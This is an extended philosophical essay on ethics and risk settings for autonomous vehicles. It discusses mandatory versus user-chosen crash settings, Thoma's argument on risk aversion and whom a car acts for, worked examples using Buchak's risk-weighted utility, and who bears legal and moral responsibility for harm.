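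Bracanović's most original argument is about fear. Suppose a healthy man goes to hospital for routine tests, and the doctors kill him and use his organs to save five dying patients. If we count only these six people, the doctors have done more good than harm. Most utilitarians still reject the practice, because once people heard about it they would be afraid to go to hospital. He thinks a mandatory setting would cause similar fear, since it would sacrifice people for happening to cross a particular street at a particular moment. He expects this fear to be more widespread, because almost everyone uses the roads.

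He thinks a more advanced mandatory setting would be even more frightening. It might consider people's health, jobs, number of children and criminal records, so the state would have to collect this information and rank citizens by it. If the system used machine learning, officials might be unable to explain its decisions, and people would suspect corruption or discrimination.

The comparison with the hospital works best for someone on the pavement who, like the man in for tests, was safe until someone decided to sacrifice them. It works less well for passengers and people in the road, who were in danger before the decision. The mandate would lower the average person's risk of dying in traffic, but Bracanović replies that killing patients for their organs could also improve everyone's chances of survival, and people would still find it terrifying.

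He does not estimate how often dilemmas would occur, however, and he claims only that the cases are similar, not that the public would be afraid. If the engineer in Techdirt is right, the fear would be far out of proportion to the danger. It could still do harm, because frightened people might refuse to use safer cars. Careful public information might reduce the fear, and so might a rule that cars never swerve onto a pavement with people on it.

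### Can a car have no setting?

Bracanović accepts that a mandatory setting would save the most lives and claims only that cars with no setting would do better than cars with personal ones. His definition rules out choosing between lives, but it does not specify what the car should do when someone is about to die.

Each car could choose a path at random. In the six-person example, it would kill one person half the time and five the other half, an average of three deaths. A car that minimises deaths would kill one, and a selfish car would kill five. These figures support Bracanović's ranking, but random choice would still kill an average of two more people per dilemma than the mandate.

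Another possible rule is to brake and stay in lane, as Hölzer recommends. This often protects everyone, but when the car cannot stop in time, it endangers the people in its lane. If the five pedestrians are in the lane, the car kills all five, just as a selfish car would, and in Steve's tunnel it kills the child.

Braking in lane is therefore a rule about who bears the risk, even though the software never counts or compares people. The lack of comparison still matters morally, since the designer can truthfully say that the car did not select the child because of who the child was or because Steve had paid for the car. "No ethics setting" can reasonably mean braking in lane in an emergency without comparing people, which avoids many of the worries about profiling.

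Krügel and Uhl argue that autonomous vehicles constantly distribute risk among road users in ordinary traffic, whether or not anyone designs them to, and that a simple rule like "hit the brakes" cannot avoid the ethical questions this raises. For example, the gap a car leaves beside a cyclist affects how much risk the cyclist bears.

Bracanović himself quotes a case from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan that illustrates the problem. Two companies sell cars that each eliminate 80% of road deaths. The remaining deaths are split equally between passengers and pedestrians with one company's cars, but with the other's, nine pedestrians die for every passenger. Many buyers would choose the second company's cars. Neither company would need a rule about whose life to save, because differences in gaps, speeds and braking distances could produce either split. Hölzer likewise warns that a system that reduces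 total crashes may still shift danger from a car's occupants to people outside it.

A government that banned ethics settings would therefore still have to decide how to divide risk in ordinary driving, or leave that decision to manufacturers. The ban would also be a single rule that every vehicle had to follow and no user could change, so Bracanović's proposal is best understood as a mandatory ethics setting with unusual content.

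### A default that users can change

Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, proposes a compromise. The authorities would require every car to start with a particular setting, and users could change it within limits. Formosa draws on research into choice architecture, which studies how the way options are presented affects what people choose. Defaults have an especially strong effect. For example, far more workers save for a pension when their employers enrol them automatically than when they have to sign up, even though anyone can opt out.

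The harm in Gogoll and Müller's argument might be smaller if most users kept the default setting. If cars were set by default to minimise deaths and only 20% of users switched to protecting passengers, the average risk in the six-person example would be 30%, compared with 83% if everyone chose to protect passengers. But users would still have a reason to switch, and news coverage of a crash in which a car sacrificed its passenger could quickly lead many of them to do so.

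Limits on what users can choose would help more. Suppose the law let passengers value their own lives at up to 1.5 times a stranger's, which is a setting of 0.6 on the knob proposed by Contissa and colleagues. If the car had to choose between five pedestrians and one passenger, it would compare 0.4 × 5 = 2 with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and still sacrifice the passenger. In the tunnel, it would compare 0.4 with 0.6 and save Steve if he had chosen that setting. Users would decide close cases, where a common rule gains little or nothing, but could not have the car kill five people to save one.

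This version of the compromise gives users some say, prevents the worst results of selfishness, and rules out Lin's most troubling menus if the limits also bar settings based on race, gender or wealth. But the child in the tunnel still has no say in Steve's choice. The compromise would not satisfy Bracanović either, because the car would still choose between lives. Buyers who refuse a car that might sacrifice them might refuse this one too, since it would kill a lone passenger to save two strangers.

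Many users would never change the default setting, so whoever chose it would in effect decide for them. Manufacturers would have a commercial reason to choose a default that favours passengers, so Formosa's plan needs a regulator or parliament to choose it instead. Many people would probably then take the default as official advice about what is right.

A default that works through inertia also conflicts with Millar's standard of informed consent, because some users who kept the unselfish setting would not know that their car was programmed to sacrifice them. If users were given an explanation and had to confirm or change the setting before their first trip, more of them would make a real choice, but more might also choose to protect themselves. A regulator could require the explanation and rely on the legal limits, rather than on users' inertia, to prevent the worst outcomes.

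## Does it matter for whom the vehicle decides?

If a car acting for its user always drove the same way as a car acting for a regulator, designers could ignore the moral proxy problem and leave it to the courts. Thoma considers two reasons to expect the two cars to drive alike, and argues that both fail when outcomes are uncertain, as they nearly always are on the road.

### Why it might make no difference

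Users may want all cars to follow a common rule when the result of one car's choice depends on what other cars do, as it does with selfish crash settings. A car that served its user well would then follow much the same rule as one that served society.

In other cases, one car's choice has no effect on any other car, so there is nothing to coordinate. It then seems that the right choice shouldn't depend on who makes it. If one car ought to swerve right in a certain emergency, every car ought to swerve right in every emergency like it. A designer who decides a thousand such cases just gives the same answer a thousand times. Thoma finds essentially this claim in an article by the philosopher Andreas Wolkenstein defending the use of trolley problems in the debate about self-driving cars.

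She objects that a way of deciding a risky choice can be reasonable when the choice is made once but unreasonable when it is made a thousand times. This is true even when the choices are independent, so users have no coordination problem that would lead them to accept the regulator's answer.

### Risk neutrality

Suppose someone offers you either £100 for certain or a 50% chance of £300. The gamble is worth £150 on average. If you are risk neutral, you gamble, because you choose the option with the best expected outcome however widely the possible outcomes are spread. If you are risk averse, you may take the £100, giving up £50 of expected winnings to avoid the chance of getting nothing.

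Economists often explain this by saying that the first £100 is more useful to you than the next £200. In a seminar talk, Thoma illustrates this using the square root of an amount of money as the measure of its usefulness. The certain £100 is then worth 10 units and the gamble 8.66 on average, so somebody who maximises expected usefulness takes the £100.

Declining usefulness doesn't explain risk aversion about the number of lives saved if the third life saved matters as much as the first. Someone who values every life equally and still prefers a safe option that saves fewer people on average shows what Thoma calls pure risk aversion, which is caution about the thing they value.

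The standard way of designing artificial agents is to have them maximise their expected score on an objective function, which rules out pure risk aversion. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook on artificial intelligence defines a rational agent in roughly these terms. If the score measures how good an outcome is, the agent will be risk neutral. Thoma thinks risk neutrality is a substantial moral commitment that people in the field seldom acknowledge.

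### The rescue and the lane change

Thoma's clearest example is a software-run rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. A risk-neutral system always chooses Accident 2, because the expected number of lives saved is 1.5 rather than 1. Thoma expects that many people with time to think would choose Accident 1, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. For readers who disagree, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34%. A risk-neutral system still chooses Accident 2, where the expected number is now 1.02, but it is hard to say what would be wrong with saving one person for certain.

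In her talk, she applies the same numbers to a self-driving bus about to hit ten people. Swerving left would certainly spare one of them, while swerving right would have a 50% chance of sparing three.

The other case is the British dual carriageway, where staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A risk-neutral car would change lanes. Thoma believes that many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two, and again finds this reasonable.

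Experiments support her claim that people are often risk averse, at least about money. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, cite studies by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the conditions, and 13% to 29% were risk neutral.

The evidence about lives is less straightforward. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatens 600 people. One would save exactly 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain option, but when they described the same results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Thoma's rescue case is about lives saved, but we could also say that Accident 1 means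 three certain deaths, while Accident 2 means an even chance of one death or four. Some people who chose Accident 1 would probably change their minds. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, accepts that sensitivity to wording makes such intuitions weaker evidence about what is right. This sensitivity is also a problem for anyone who wants to crowd-source a car's attitude to risk.

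### The same choices many times over

A human driver will probably never face the lane case, and certainly not 100,000 times, but a designer whose software runs in millions of cars decides all these cases at once. Thoma therefore asks what the designer should choose if the same option must apply every time and the outcomes are independent. The table gives exact probabilities for her two examples.

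| | Cautious option every time | Risk-neutral option every time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rescues | 100 people saved for certain | 150 saved on average; 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100 |
| 100,000 lane encounters | 300 deaths on average; 0.14% chance of fewer than 250 | 200 deaths on average; 0.7% chance of more than 250 |

Thoma slightly underestimates the chance of fewer than 250 deaths, which she puts at less than 0.1%, but this doesn't affect her argument. Always changing lanes has only about a one in ten thousand chance of killing more people than always staying. From the designer's point of view, it seems unreasonable to accept about 100 extra deaths to avoid that risk.

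She concludes that a car acting for its user may sometimes need to be risk averse, whereas a car acting for its designers or for society should be risk neutral. Imposing the risk-neutral design only replaces the choice a cautious user would have made with a different one, without changing the odds in any single encounter.

The argument needs either a very large number of cases or a big difference between the options, which is easy to miss because Thoma uses round numbers. Over 1,000 lane encounters, always changing lanes has about a 27% chance of killing more people than always staying. In the version of the rescue case with a 34% chance of success, the gamble saves fewer people 46% of the time over 100 rescues, and it would take about 27,000 rescues to bring that figure below 1%. A national regulator may well decide for that many cases, but a small company testing fifty cars does not, even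 though it is a high-level agent by Thoma's definition.

### Personal risk settings

If cars should act for their users, and reasonable users differ in how cautious they are, personal ethics settings are incomplete without personal risk settings. Thoma observes that supporters of user choice usually leave risk settings out. The ethical knob, for example, only weights expected deaths, so it is risk neutral at every setting. In the lane case, where the passenger is safe, the knob would have no effect.

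Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways of giving an artificial agent an attitude to risk. Developers could build a proxy that copies its user's attitude, or offer a small menu of ready-made attitudes, much as pension companies offer conservative, moderate and aggressive funds. They lean towards the menu, partly because different methods of measuring a person's attitude to risk give inconsistent results, and partly because a copy of a reckless user would be reckless. For a vehicle, that could mean copying a driver who is happy to go 30 mph over the limit.

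A label such as "cautious" could easily mislead a car buyer. In the lane case, the risk-averse car stays close to the pedestrian to rule out the crash that kills two, whereas most people would expect a cautious car to keep well away from pedestrians. It also matters what the user is cautious about. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who hates being late, whose car calculates that speeding gives the best chance of arriving on time.

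Designers who offer no risk setting have to guess users' attitudes to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If you drive a carpool and find that the back seat belts are broken, you need everyone's permission to drive them anyway, but not to arrive late because you fixed the belts. On this principle, a car that acts for an unknown user should be quite risk averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that people also have a complaint when someone's caution costs them a benefit. Each of the three victims at Accident 2 could say that the safe choice gave up their chance of rescue for the sake of one person.

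### How cautious would a user have to be?

Buchak also developed risk-weighted expected utility, a theory of how to make risk-averse choices. Thoma mentions it as one way to allow for reasonable caution but doesn't apply it to her cases. Applying it shows that the two cases are less alike than they look.

The theory starts with the worst result an option could have, then adds each possible improvement on that result. Ordinary expected value multiplies an improvement by its probability. Buchak multiplies it by r(p), a function of the probability that is usually smaller, so good outcomes count for less. Her working example is r(p) = p², which turns a 50% chance into a weight of 25%. In the rescue case, this gives:

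- Accident 1: 1
- Accident 2: 0 + 0.5² × 3 = 0.75

The cautious choice wins, as Thoma expects. In the lane case, the values are negative because they count deaths:

- Staying in lane: −1 + 0.997² × 1 ≈ −0.006
- Changing lanes: −2 + 0.999² × 2 ≈ −0.004

Changing lanes is still better, as it is for a risk-neutral car. Squaring roughly doubles the weight of any small chance of harm, so the 0.3% chance counts as about 0.6% and the 0.1% chance as about 0.2%, and the comparison stays the same.

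The choice would reverse only if the exponent were raised to about 480. Anyone that cautious would rather save one person for certain than take a 99% chance of saving a hundred.

A better candidate is r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), which gives a small chance of harm a weight equal to its square root. Staying in lane then scores about −0.055 and changing lanes about −0.063, so the car stays. The same function gives Accident 2 a value of 0.88, so it supports the cautious choice in both cases. In ordinary driving, however, it would count a one-in-a-million chance of killing a cyclist as one in a thousand, and a car that weighed risks like that might never overtake.

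The car would also stay in lane if it treated a crash that kills two people as more than three times as bad as a crash that kills one. Some people may believe this, but it conflicts with the assumption that every death counts equally, which Thoma needs for her example of pure risk aversion. In her talk, she notes that a rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome would favour staying, and that a less extreme rule, which only gives extra weight to bad outcomes, might be enough. The calculation suggests that only an unusual kind of extra weight would keep the car in lane.

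People who would stay in lane may have a different reason. The pedestrian is already in danger, while changing lanes would endanger two people who would otherwise be safe. Many people think it is worse to impose a new risk than to leave an existing one alone. Thoma asks readers to assume that everything else is equal, but their intuitions don't always reflect that assumption. Zhao avoids the difficulty by setting aside all cases that involve actively imposing a risk of harm. The rescue case therefore seems much better evidence for reasonable risk aversion than the lane case, even though the lane case is closer to the debate about cars.

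### Samuelson's bet

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson wrote about a colleague who refused to bet on a single coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses. The rescue case has the same structure, because going to Accident 2 either gains two lives or loses one compared with saving one person for certain. In both cases, the chance of a net loss after a hundred rounds is 0.04%.

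Samuelson thought his colleague was inconsistent. Suppose the colleague would refuse a toss no matter how much he had already won or lost. Then after 99 tosses he would refuse the hundredth, so a hundred tosses can't be better than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 can't be better than 98, and so on down to the single toss he has already turned down.

Thoma replies that nobody has to be inconsistent when the decision is about cars, because the user and the designer are different people. The user faces one choice and may be cautious, while the designer faces the whole series of choices and should not be. In the abstract of her talk, she adds that standard theory rules out holding both attitudes but doesn't determine which one a person who holds both should give up.

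A user may face more than one choice, however. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) had herself argued that rational people are guided by their attitudes to long courses of action, and that Buchak's theory then has roughly the same implications as standard expected utility theory. Even a few repetitions can be enough. With r(p) = p², a single plan for three rescues has a value of 3.09 if the team always gambles and 3 if it always plays safe. So a cautious person who planned for all three decisions together would gamble every time.

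Zhao goes further, arguing that even if nearly identical emergencies never recur, each decision still belongs to the long series of risky moral decisions that a person makes over a lifetime, and to the even longer series that people make collectively. Everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer a policy of choosing the best expected outcome throughout such a series. If each choice should follow the policy we prefer for the whole series, we should ignore risk every time. Steve and the regulator would then want the same car, and Thoma's reason for thinking that the moral proxy problem affects design would no longer hold.

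In a footnote to the chapter, she answers that even a user should be risk neutral about risks they run very often, but that the emergencies she discusses are rare in one person's life and have very high stakes. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* gives this some mathematical support. Wilkinson proves that for many cautious attitudes, enough repetition leads to the risk-neutral choice, but also finds that risk aversion can survive when a decision has particularly high stakes, comes near the end of a person's life, or is between options of equal expected value.

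Thoma's distinction seems to hold for emergencies on the road, because a crash that might kill two people would outweigh almost every other risky choice a driver makes. It is less convincing for the rescue centre, because she counts a local authority that uses such a system as a low-level agent, even though an authority could easily face three similar decisions in a few years.

Frequent risks need more careful treatment than her footnote suggests. Someone might overtake 5,000 cyclists in a lifetime, but if each pass has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the cyclist, the chance of killing anyone is only about 0.5%. The risk doesn't average out for that driver the way it does for a regulator who expects ten deaths in ten million passes. A cautious user could therefore care about the small chance of a much worse crash, such as a head-on collision with a van full of people, even when they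 face the choice between the two risks every week.

### What would the people at risk want?

Thoma's claim that a risk-averse user would not endorse a risk-neutral design may be true of users who imagine themselves making the decision, but users also walk along roads and ride in other people's cars. Suppose you are equally likely to be any of the three people in danger in the lane case. Your chance of dying is 0.3% divided by three, or 0.1%, if the car stays in its lane, and 0.2% divided by three, or about 0.07%, if it changes lanes. In the rescue case, if you are equally likely to be any of the four victims, your chance of survival is 25% if the team goes to Accident 1 and 37.5% if it goes to Accident 2.

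If you are a potential victim, you either die or you don't, so you want the smaller chance of dying however risk-averse you are. A user who prefers to save one person for certain is being cautious about how many strangers survive, which gives the strangers themselves no reason to accept worse odds. This partly restores the idea that users would agree to a common rule, since as potential victims they could all accept a risk-neutral design.

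But people won't all be equally likely to be in each position. In the lane case, changing lanes is better for pedestrians and worse for people in other cars. The risk-neutral design is in your interest only if you would be the pedestrian in more than a quarter of the encounters that put you in danger. Someone who drives everywhere would be worse off under it, as they could be under a mandate to minimise deaths.

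Thoma could answer that people are entitled to moral views about strangers' lives, and that a car acting for its user should respect those views. Somebody might sincerely believe that a rescue service should never come back having saved nobody. But it's not clear why the user's attitude to risk should determine what happens to other people. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, by Mogensen, describes the principle of deferring to other people's risk attitudes, or else being cautious, as a rule about the person our choice affects. In Buchak's carpool, you need permission from the people without seat belts. In the lane case, the user is safe, and the people in danger are the pedestrian and the two people in the other car. The principle is therefore a poor basis for a default that reflects the user's caution.

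### When the same mistake happens everywhere

The case for risk-neutral design depends on bad luck averaging out, and Thoma assumes that her cases are independent. But cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that automated systems are often very numerous and correlated, and cite sudden crashes in financial markets where computers do much of the trading.

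Repetition gives no protection if the risks are perfectly correlated. Suppose all 100 rescues at Accident 2 depend on the same untested cutting tool, which either works every time or never works. Always gambling then has a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, while always playing safe saves 100. The designer faces the same choice as in a single rescue, but with a hundred times as many lives at stake, and caution is as reasonable as it was for the single rescue.

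Partial correlation is more realistic. In the lane case, suppose there is a 95% chance that the true risk of a crash when changing lanes is 0.05%, and a 5% chance that a software flaw makes it 1.05%. The average risk is still 0.1%, so a risk-neutral car would still change lanes. Over 100,000 encounters, the most likely result is about 100 deaths, but there is a 5% chance of about 2,100. Always staying in lane would cause about 300. With Buchak's squared probabilities, the two policies are nearly equal, at 295 weighted deaths for changing lanes and 300 for staying, so a regulator that preferred cars to stay in lane would not be making an obvious mistake.

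Thoma's example leaves out that regulators need not settle all 100,000 cases at once. If the flaw exists, the first 1,000 lane changes would cause about ten crashes instead of one or none. A regulator that monitored the crash figures could order a software update long before 2,000 people had died. So correlated risks give high-level agents a good reason to introduce a policy gradually, and a weaker reason to make each car permanently cautious.

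### Where does one artificial agent end?

Shared software also makes it harder to say what is acting on the user's behalf. Conitzer (2019) points out in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that a manufacturer may update all its cars together, using data that some of them have recorded. It is then awkward to think of each car as having its own artificial agent, because the cars look more like parts of one large system.

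Conitzer calls the problem of drawing these boundaries identity design. Designers could give every user a separate agent that represents only that user's interests, or they could run more of the system centrally. They can also draw the boundary differently for different purposes. Cars might put their own passengers first but share all their data, or treat everyone alike but keep each passenger's location private. The boundary also depends on what the system remembers. If a shared taxi erased everything it knew about one passenger before it picked up the next, we might say that each passenger had a different agent, even though the car was the same.

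Conitzer also describes two cars of the same make that meet on the road, each acting for its owner, in a prisoner's dilemma between driving aggressively and driving defensively. He notes that whoever designs their algorithm can simply commit both cars to driving defensively. One could argue that even a selfish car should drive defensively, because both cars run the same algorithm and each is therefore sure to do what the other does. Conitzer is not fully convinced by the underlying decision theory, which he thinks has unacceptable results in other cases.

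The number of agents in a fleet doesn't settle whom they should act for. If a whole fleet is one agent, it seems to face all of Thoma's 100,000 encounters, and no agent faces just one, which would favour risk neutrality. But a law firm is also a single organisation, with shared files and training, and it still owes each client separate loyalty. One central system could likewise apply Steve's risk setting in Steve's car and his neighbour's setting in the neighbour's car. Conitzer's question does show that this arrangement would be a design choice, and that selling each customer a separate car doesn't automatically produce it.

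### The cost of each answer

If cars act for their users and some users are cautious, more people will almost certainly die. In the lane case, universal caution would lead to about 100 extra deaths per 100,000 encounters. Thoma points out that regulators would have to stand by while this happened, and that designers would have to ignore the foreseeable results of their work. She thinks supporters of user choice have not acknowledged this consequence.

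A reader of her article for the London School of Economics raised another difficulty. If an individual can reasonably choose either accident in the rescue case, designers can't work out what to build by taking the individual's point of view. A personal risk setting would solve this by letting each user choose. Without one, designers would have to rely on a survey or a default, and both have the problems already described.

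Risk-neutral cars also have drawbacks. They would sometimes save nobody when they could certainly have saved someone, and their users would have to live with a choice they would never have made. Governments and technology companies would also gain control over decisions that millions of individuals used to make. Thoma regards this as a major change in how society distributes moral decisions, even if the results are better. She suggests in her talk that imposing an attitude to risk on users might be paternalistic in a way that protecting third parties is not, though she accepts that this objection again assumes the decision belongs to the user.

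How much users lose depends on why they are cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish people who see caution as a good way of getting what they want from people who value it for itself. Someone who stays in lane because they want fewer deaths has little reason to object to a policy that almost certainly leads to fewer deaths, but someone who thinks taking the gamble is wrong in itself has lost something even if it turns out well.

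Saying that a car acts for everyone at once doesn't avoid the choice. Users, designers and regulators could negotiate, but Thoma notes that they would first have to agree on whether to consider one encounter or 100,000. She thinks the right answer may vary with context, but that designers can't satisfy both points of view when they conflict.

A regulator could still limit the damage by letting users choose a cautious setting only where this makes the expected outcome at most slightly worse, say by 5%. In the version of the rescue case with a 34% chance of success, this rule would permit the certain rescue, which saves only 2% fewer people on average. It would forbid the certain rescue in the original version, where it saves a third fewer, and would also forbid staying in lane, which causes 50% more deaths on average than changing lanes. Users would keep some say over close decisions but could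 no longer make most of the choices that Thoma finds reasonable for an individual.

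## Who answers for harm under a setting the user chose?

Suppose Steve has set his car to egoistic mode, and in the tunnel it kills the child. The child's parents may want compensation, an admission that somebody did wrong, or a criminal conviction, and different parties may be answerable for each. Steve chose the setting but was not driving. The manufacturer wrote the software and let him choose, and a regulator approved the car. Supporters of personal ethics settings think Steve's choice makes him answerable in a way that a passenger in an ordinary self-driving car is not.

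### The responsibility gap

Companies took different positions after the first serious crashes. According to *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, Google accepted partial responsibility in 2016 when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus. After a fatal crash that year in a car using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Tesla emphasised that customers had to take "control and responsibility". That position makes some sense when a driver has to supervise the car, but none when a passenger is asleep in an autonomous vehicle. If the engineers could not have predicted what the software would do either, it may be unfair to blame anyone, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

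Soltanzadeh and colleagues define the gap more exactly as a situation where a morally significant incident was controllable, so it makes sense to look for someone responsible, yet nobody can fairly bear the responsibility. In their example, a society where thunderstorms are rare reasonably decides not to require expensive lightning rods. Lightning then strikes a building and kills several people. A rod would have saved them, but the builders broke no rule, the officials judged the evidence properly, and the makers of lightning rods sold nothing faulty.

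If the law lets manufacturers ignore how their autonomous vehicles distribute harm, the vehicles could cause deaths for which neither programmers nor users are responsible, because the programmers have neglected no duty and the users have no control. Soltanzadeh and colleagues think ethics settings would change this by making manufacturers responsible for including the setting and users responsible for what they select. They compare this to the invention of bicycle helmets, which gave manufacturers a duty to make safe helmets and riders a duty to wear them.

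A mandatory setting, however, would also close the responsibility gap. If a parliament required every car to minimise deaths, the public would know which legislators had made the decision and could vote them out. The gap is therefore a good reason to have some ethics setting, but it favours user choice only if individuals, rather than governments, should answer for these decisions.

A setting also determines only part of what happens in a crash. If Steve chose impartial mode and the car hit a pedestrian because its sensors missed her, his choice made no difference. A user whose setting led to the deaths in Lin's truck case would have controlled the setting but not foreseen the deaths. Soltanzadeh and colleagues claim only that settings narrow the responsibility gap, and no setting could close it, because cases like these would remain.

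### Moral luck

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that individual users should not answer for particular crashes. They had in mind users who cannot influence how the car behaves, but much of their argument also applies to users who choose a setting.

It starts from an example of the kind the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous. A man is driving 10 mph too fast when a child runs out from behind some parked cars, and he cannot stop in time. Many other people drove just as carelessly that day and hit nobody. Nagel thinks the man has reason to blame himself greatly and the others only slightly, although only chance separates them. This is called moral luck, and Nagel limits it to people who had already done something wrong. A careful driver who kills a child will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for.

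Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely without fault, because everyone who drives knowingly puts other people at some risk. They argue that conduct ranges continuously from blameless to outrageous, so it would be absurd for luck to have no effect on blame at one end of the range and a large effect a small step away. They conclude that users of autonomous vehicles should answer only for the risk they all take. All users would share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, possibly based partly on mileage, and none would face criminal charges for using the car.

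Suppose ten million cars with a selfish setting cause five extra deaths a year. If each user answers only for their own car's crashes, five users answer for one death each and the other 9,999,995 answer for none. If all the users share responsibility equally, each answers for one two-millionth of a death. Sharing seems fairer, since they all made the same choice and the five were just unlucky.

But users who chose different settings differ in more than luck. Someone who picked altruistic mode contributed nothing to those five deaths, and it would be odd to charge them for it. Only users who chose the same setting should therefore share the burden, which insurers could arrange by pricing each setting separately. Users would still answer for their choice, as Soltanzadeh and colleagues want, but they would answer for the risk it created, whether or not a crash followed.

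Choosing a setting does weaken another of Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's arguments. They say it would be a kind of defamation for the state to blame a user for a death that the user had no real chance to prevent. They doubt that idle passengers could stay alert enough to step in, since even human-driven cars in Germany averaged only about one injury accident every 1.46 million kilometres. Steve cannot make this excuse if he chose egoistic mode, because he had as long as he liked to think about it. The state could truthfully say that he had decided to let somebody else die in his place, but not that he had behaved worse than everyone else with the same setting.

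A shared fund would pay the child's parents, but they would still have nobody to blame. Some philosophers call this a retribution gap, where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. Steve would be the obvious target. But if the law had allowed his setting, punishing him would make one unlucky user suffer for a choice that society had allowed millions to make. If the choice is bad enough to punish, it would be fairer to ban it for everyone.

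### Can users and designers share responsibility?

A popular view is that designers, manufacturers and users should share responsibility for what a machine does. Thoma thinks her argument about risk makes this view harder to defend. In the lane case, she finds it unfair to hold designers responsible for the 100 or so extra deaths that cautious cars would cause over 100,000 encounters, because accepting that total makes sense only from the user's position. It seems equally unfair to hold a user responsible when a risk-neutral machine gambles and saves nobody, since the user would never have endorsed that decision.

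Thoma holds that anyone who will be responsible for a decision has some claim to have it framed from their own position. When users and designers would choose differently, no car can satisfy both claims.

This is convincing when one side had no say. If the law forced manufacturers to offer a cautious setting, it would be unfair to blame them for the extra deaths. But a manufacturer that offered the setting to attract customers foresaw those deaths and made money from the decision. Similarly, a user who bought a risk-neutral car after a clear explanation has accepted its policy, even if they would have chosen differently in a single emergency.

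Parties who share responsibility can also answer for different things. A car-hire company answers for the brakes and its customer for the speed, and neither has to justify the other's decision. Similarly, a manufacturer could answer for the car's predictions, for how the settings are explained and for the range of settings offered, while the user answers for the setting they chose within that range.

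Responsibility for the hundred extra deaths is harder to assign. A cautious setting adds 0.001 expected deaths in one lane encounter, and only the manufacturer and the regulator can see or change the total across the fleet. If they answer for the range of settings, they must also answer for what that range will foreseeably do when thousands of people use it. Manufacturers and regulators therefore still face Thoma's difficulty. They would have to defend a total that looks bad from their position by saying that users had a right to bring it about.

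Her argument is mainly about who deserves blame, so it has less force against sharing the cost of compensation. The law often makes people pay without finding that they chose badly, for instance because they profit from an activity or can easily insure against the harm it causes.

### Would choosing make users feel responsible?

Users may feel responsible for a crash whatever philosophers and courts decide. Thoma notes that they made the final decision to use the car, that their own lives may have been at stake, and that they often see the harm and have to live with the memory. She thinks feeling responsible for something without any control over it is a considerable burden. A personal setting would give Steve some control, but it could also make the memory worse, because he couldn't tell himself that the choice was never his, as a passenger could if the car had followed a mandatory rule.

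Before a crash, a setting may have the opposite effect and make a harmful choice feel easier. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous paper, cites 2025 experiments by Köbis and colleagues on people who delegated tasks to machines. People were more willing to bring about dishonest results when they could give the machine a general goal or let it learn from examples. "Protect the passengers" is a general goal, and someone who could not bring themselves to type "run over the child" might select it comfortably.

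The anonymous paper proposes that when a highly personalised machine reliably does what we would have done, its actions feel like our own, and we stop checking them for signs that something is wrong. The paper presents this as a prediction to test, and its main example is an investment program that trades constantly. Steve's car might use its crash setting once in his life, which gives him little to get used to. The theory fits the cyclist case better, because a user whose car has passed cyclists at the same distance for five years has probably stopped noticing how close it gets.

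If both effects are real, users will feel least responsible when they choose a setting and most responsible after someone has died, which is too late to affect their choice. A regulator could make users feel some of that responsibility earlier by requiring them to read a plain description of what a setting might do to a pedestrian before they confirm it.

### A driver, a programmer and a passenger

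Criminal law treats a person who reacts in an emergency differently from one who planned for it. Contissa and colleagues compare a human driver who did not cause the danger, the programmer of a car with fixed behaviour, and a passenger who set the ethical knob. The table gives their view of each person's legal position if the vehicle stays on course.

| Result of staying on course | Human driver | Programmer | Passenger with a knob |
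|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians die; one passer-by lives | Can be justified | Doubtful | Not justified, whatever the setting |
| One pedestrian dies; the person in the car lives | Necessity defence | Depends on the country | Necessity defence may apply |
| Several pedestrians die; the person in the car lives | Necessity defence | Not justified anywhere | Necessity defence may apply |

In the top row, the driver can rely on the distinction between acts and omissions. He did not steer at anybody, and the law condemns deliberate killing more than letting people die. The programmer and the knob's user cannot rely on this distinction so easily, because both made their decisions long before the crash. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* makes the same point about software, where every instruction, whether to brake, steer or do neither, is a developer's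 act. On a bend, even "going straight" is unclear, since it could mean following the road or carrying on into a field.

The other two rows depend on necessity, a defence for people who break the law to escape a grave danger. The rules vary between countries, but Contissa and colleagues find two common requirements. The person must face a present danger of serious bodily harm that they did not voluntarily cause and cannot otherwise avoid, and their response must be proportionate to that danger. A driver in Steve's tunnel seems to qualify, because he would die if he swerved.

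The programmer is not in danger, but some legal systems extend the necessity defence to people who step in to save somebody else. There, the programmer could lawfully choose to save either the passenger or the pedestrian. In other systems, either choice could be an arbitrary decision about who lives. Contissa and colleagues think no legal system would let a programmer sacrifice several pedestrians for one passenger. The knob returns the decision to a person whose own life is at stake, so the law might excuse a choice it would not accept from a manufacturer. The user might still have to pay damages, because necessity removes only criminal liability.

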